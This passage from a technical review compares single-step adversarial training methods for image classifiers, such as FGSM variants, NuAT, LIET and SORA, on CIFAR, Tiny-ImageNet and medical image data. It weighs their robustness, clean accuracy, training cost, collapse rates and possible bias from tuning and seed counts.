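| LIET | sign | 80.68% | 49.99% | 1.31 | – | 26.64% |
| NuAT | sign | 80.98% | 50.10% | 1.47 | – | 14.41% |
| Weight-average reset | sign | 79.68% | 50.45% | about 1.9 | 0 of 4 | 27.15% |
| ZeroGrad | sign, small entries dropped | 75.85% | 45.94% | 0.96 | – | 25.00% |
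| FGSM-PCO | sign, bi-level | 84.69% | 48.52% | 1.50 | – | 19.97% |
| ℓp step | smoothed | 82.18% | 46.77% | 1.02 | 0 of 3 | 24.27% |
| ℓp step, noise and consistency | smoothed | 78.23% | 49.62% | 1.42 | 0 of 3 | 26.40% |
| FGSM, noise and consistency | sign | 71.14% | 45.96% | 1.40 | 1 of 3 | – |

The collapse counts are for CIFAR-10, and one of the four reset runs avoided failure only because of the resets. The reset's relative running time is Pan's 1.05 hours divided by the benchmark's time for FGSM, an estimate that assumes similar hardware. Small differences in running time mean little, since random-start FGSM took 5% less time than plain FGSM despite doing slightly more work.

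### Earlier claims under the same conditions

Pan and Yao conclude that the methods rank in broadly the same order on all three data sets, but NuAT is the best of their single-step methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst on CIFAR-100. Pan's own training loss includes a penalty similar to NuAT's. At a penalty weight of 4, which worked on CIFAR-10, his AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.2%, and at a weight between 1 and 1.5 it was 26–27%. NuAT might therefore also do much better on CIFAR-100 if it were better tuned.

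FGSM-PCO's CIFAR-10 score is close to the 48.04% that Wang and colleagues reported, but on CIFAR-100 it is less robust than FGSM with a random start. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it scores only 11.24%, against 14.87% for plain FGSM. Its scores hardly vary between seeds, so an occasional collapse can't explain the poor averages. The results support Wang and colleagues' own warning about data sets with many classes.

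GradAlign is stable here but hard to justify, because it takes almost three times as long to train as N-FGSM and does no better, allowing for the spread between seeds.

The benchmark also reverses the ranking of N-FGSM and the ℓp step. Mehouachi and Jabari had found the ℓp step 0.8 points better under AutoAttack at 8/255 with wide residual networks. Under the shared protocol, N-FGSM leads by 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, although the ℓp step's clean accuracy is nearly four points higher on both. Noise with a sign step therefore gives at least as much robustness as a smoothed step without noise. The ℓp step's largest lead over N-FGSM was at 16/255, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

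### One recipe, two attack steps

Mehouachi and Jabari changed only the attack step in the benchmark's FGSM code. They chose β = 0.04 from five values using the CIFAR-10 validation images. The ℓp step alone reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, 9.5 points more than FGSM. It took 2% more training time, and none of the three runs collapsed.

They then added two components that the strongest single-step methods share. The attack starts from the image plus uniform noise of up to ε per pixel value, and does not clip the resulting perturbation to the budget. The training loss also includes a consistency term, which penalises the squared difference between the network's output scores at the noisy start and at the attacked image. With both additions, AutoAttack accuracy rose to 49.62%, while clean accuracy fell by four points and the cost rose to 1.42 times that of FGSM.

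The control used the same recipe with the sign step. One of its three runs collapsed at epoch 37, when validation accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 47% to 16%. That run's best checkpoint, from four epochs earlier, scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two runs averaged 49.34%, with clean accuracy of 75.39%, about three points below the ℓp version.

When the sign step didn't collapse, it was practically as robust as the ℓp step. The 0.28-point difference is comparable to the spread between seeds. The reasons to prefer the ℓp step are its stability and higher clean accuracy.

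The evidence on stability is weak. Even if the attack step made no difference, a single collapse among six runs would have a 50% chance of occurring in the sign-step group. Three runs without a collapse are also compatible with a collapse rate of up to 63%.

The control doesn't separate the effects of smoothness and step size either. For a normally distributed gradient, β = 0.04 gives p ≈ 37 and a step about 80% as long as the sign step, equivalent to a sign step of about 6.4/255. The shorter step may be enough to explain the stability. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's early-stopped runs, shortening plain FGSM's step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised PGD accuracy by 9.0 points, close to the 9.5 points that the ℓp step gained over FGSM here.

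The clean accuracy is harder to explain by the step's size alone. When de Jorge and colleagues shortened a sign step with noise from 8/255 to 6/255, clean accuracy rose by 3.4 points but PGD accuracy fell by 3.8. The ℓp recipe gained nearly as much clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. This is the best evidence so far that the ℓp step has an effect that a shorter sign step would not, but it comes from a comparison of three runs with two. Training the same recipe with a sign step of 6.4/255 would settle much of the question.

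Smoothing isn't necessary for the best scores. NuAT (50.10%), LIET (49.99%) and the weight-average reset (50.45%) all keep the sign, and all are slightly more robust than the ℓp recipe under AutoAttack. Under PGD-50, the ℓp recipe scores 56.12%, higher than any method in the benchmark, including multi-step PGD. Its accuracy falls by 6.5 points between PGD-50 and AutoAttack, compared with 3.7 for PGD training with averaged weights. LIET loses 6.0 points, so the larger drop isn't unique to the smoothed step.

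### Compared with multi-step training

Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights takes about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, the weight-average reset matches PGD's robust accuracy in a little over half the training time, and NuAT and LIET come within half a point of PGD in about 40% of PGD's training time. On CIFAR-100, the reset beats PGD by 0.25 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the reset reaches 20.47% robust accuracy, compared with 19.88% for LIET and 19.77% for PGD.

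LIET and the ℓp recipe are less accurate than PGD on clean images. On CIFAR-100, LIET's robustness is within 0.3 points of PGD's, but it classifies only 50.47% of clean images correctly, compared with 53.11% for the ℓp recipe and 57.62% for PGD. Some methods also need more memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PCO used 13.84 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for plain FGSM.

The absence of two-step PGD from this benchmark matters most for the slower methods. Going by the number of passes through the network, two-step PGD should take 1.5 times as long as FGSM, about the same as NuAT, FGSM-PCO or the ℓp recipe. Three-step PGD should take twice as long as FGSM, which is close to the time the reset takes. These methods have beaten a baseline that takes about twice as long as they do or more, but nobody has shown in this benchmark that they beat multi-step training that takes the same time.

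### Seeds, tuning and who ran the tests

The leading methods differ by a few tenths of a point. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error for a single network's accuracy near 50% is about half a point. The error is smaller for a difference between two methods, because both are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones. Pan found that the same images tended to be hard for different healthy networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The reset's lead of 0.46 points over LIET on CIFAR-10 is larger than the variation between seeds would suggest, but still small.

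Three seeds are too few to measure how often a method collapses. Pan counted 11 collapses among the benchmark's 63 CIFAR-10 runs, or about one in six, but didn't break the count down by method. A method that collapses in one run in six has a 58% chance of completing three runs without a collapse.

Pan, like Mehouachi and Jabari, compared new runs with the benchmark's published scores instead of retraining the competing methods. Using the same code and settings reduces the error this introduces, but differences in hardware or software versions could still shift results by a few tenths. Mehouachi and Jabari reran FGSM to measure its speed, but they report the benchmark's accuracy for it, so there is no direct check that their runs agree with the benchmark's.

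Tuning may favour the newer methods. Pan tuned the weights of his two penalty terms separately for each data set. With the Tiny-ImageNet weights, his method scored 26.10% on CIFAR-100, below LIET, and it took the lead only after further tuning. He lists AutoAttack scores for the settings he tried. If he used those scores to choose the final setting, the test images influenced his choice and the final score is slightly optimistic. The ℓp recipe benefited less from tuning on CIFAR-100, where Mehouachi and Jabari reused the β from CIFAR-10.

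Some of the methods tested were developed by the people running the tests. Pan is the first author of the benchmark, the CR attack, the reset, LIET and three related methods that start from a perturbation shared by many images. These include five of the eight most robust single-step methods on CIFAR-10. This doesn't imply that the tests were unfair, and the code is public, but authors usually know best how to get good results from their own methods.

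### SORA and less familiar images

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA, the sign step with an adaptive length, under their own protocol. Their scores are not comparable with those in the benchmark because the schedule, the baseline settings and half of the data sets differ. But their tests include medical images, on which several methods that look safe on CIFAR-10 fail. The results are for a PreActResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three seeds. TissueMNIST comes from the same collection as PathMNIST.

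| Training (SORA protocol) | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | TissueMNIST, clean | TissueMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 60.34% | 1.03% | 52.32% | 0.12% |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.77% | 55.41% | 15.51% |
| ZeroGrad | 67.22% | 1.21% | 57.36% | 0.01% |
| MultiGrad | 82.11% | 24.94% | 61.79% | 15.92% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 57.47% | 48.15% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 58.86% | 47.06% |
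| Two-step PGD | 83.49% | 40.84% | 59.40% | 46.75% |
| Ten-step PGD | 77.62% | 50.70% | 57.75% | 48.56% |

N-FGSM is steady at 47.77% in the benchmark but has almost no robustness on PathMNIST. SORA does well on both data sets with the same settings, but Teymourian and colleagues did some of their tuning on PathMNIST. On TissueMNIST, where they did no tuning, N-FGSM was slightly more robust than SORA on all four networks they tried, though SORA had higher clean accuracy.

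Multi-step training is still clearly more robust than SORA on PathMNIST, by 15 points with ten-step PGD and by five points with two-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step methods may be better when computing time isn't a major concern.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 57.26% on clean images, compared with 15.52% and 49.38% for N-FGSM. Each ImageNet-100 result comes from a single run.

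The network can matter as much as the training method. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training of a small vision transformer, a network built from attention layers instead of convolutions, did not collapse and reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack. SORA reached 21.71% and two-step PGD 22.21%. On PathMNIST, the same kind of network scored 8.02% after FGSM training, 25.74% with SORA and 43.09% with two-step PGD.
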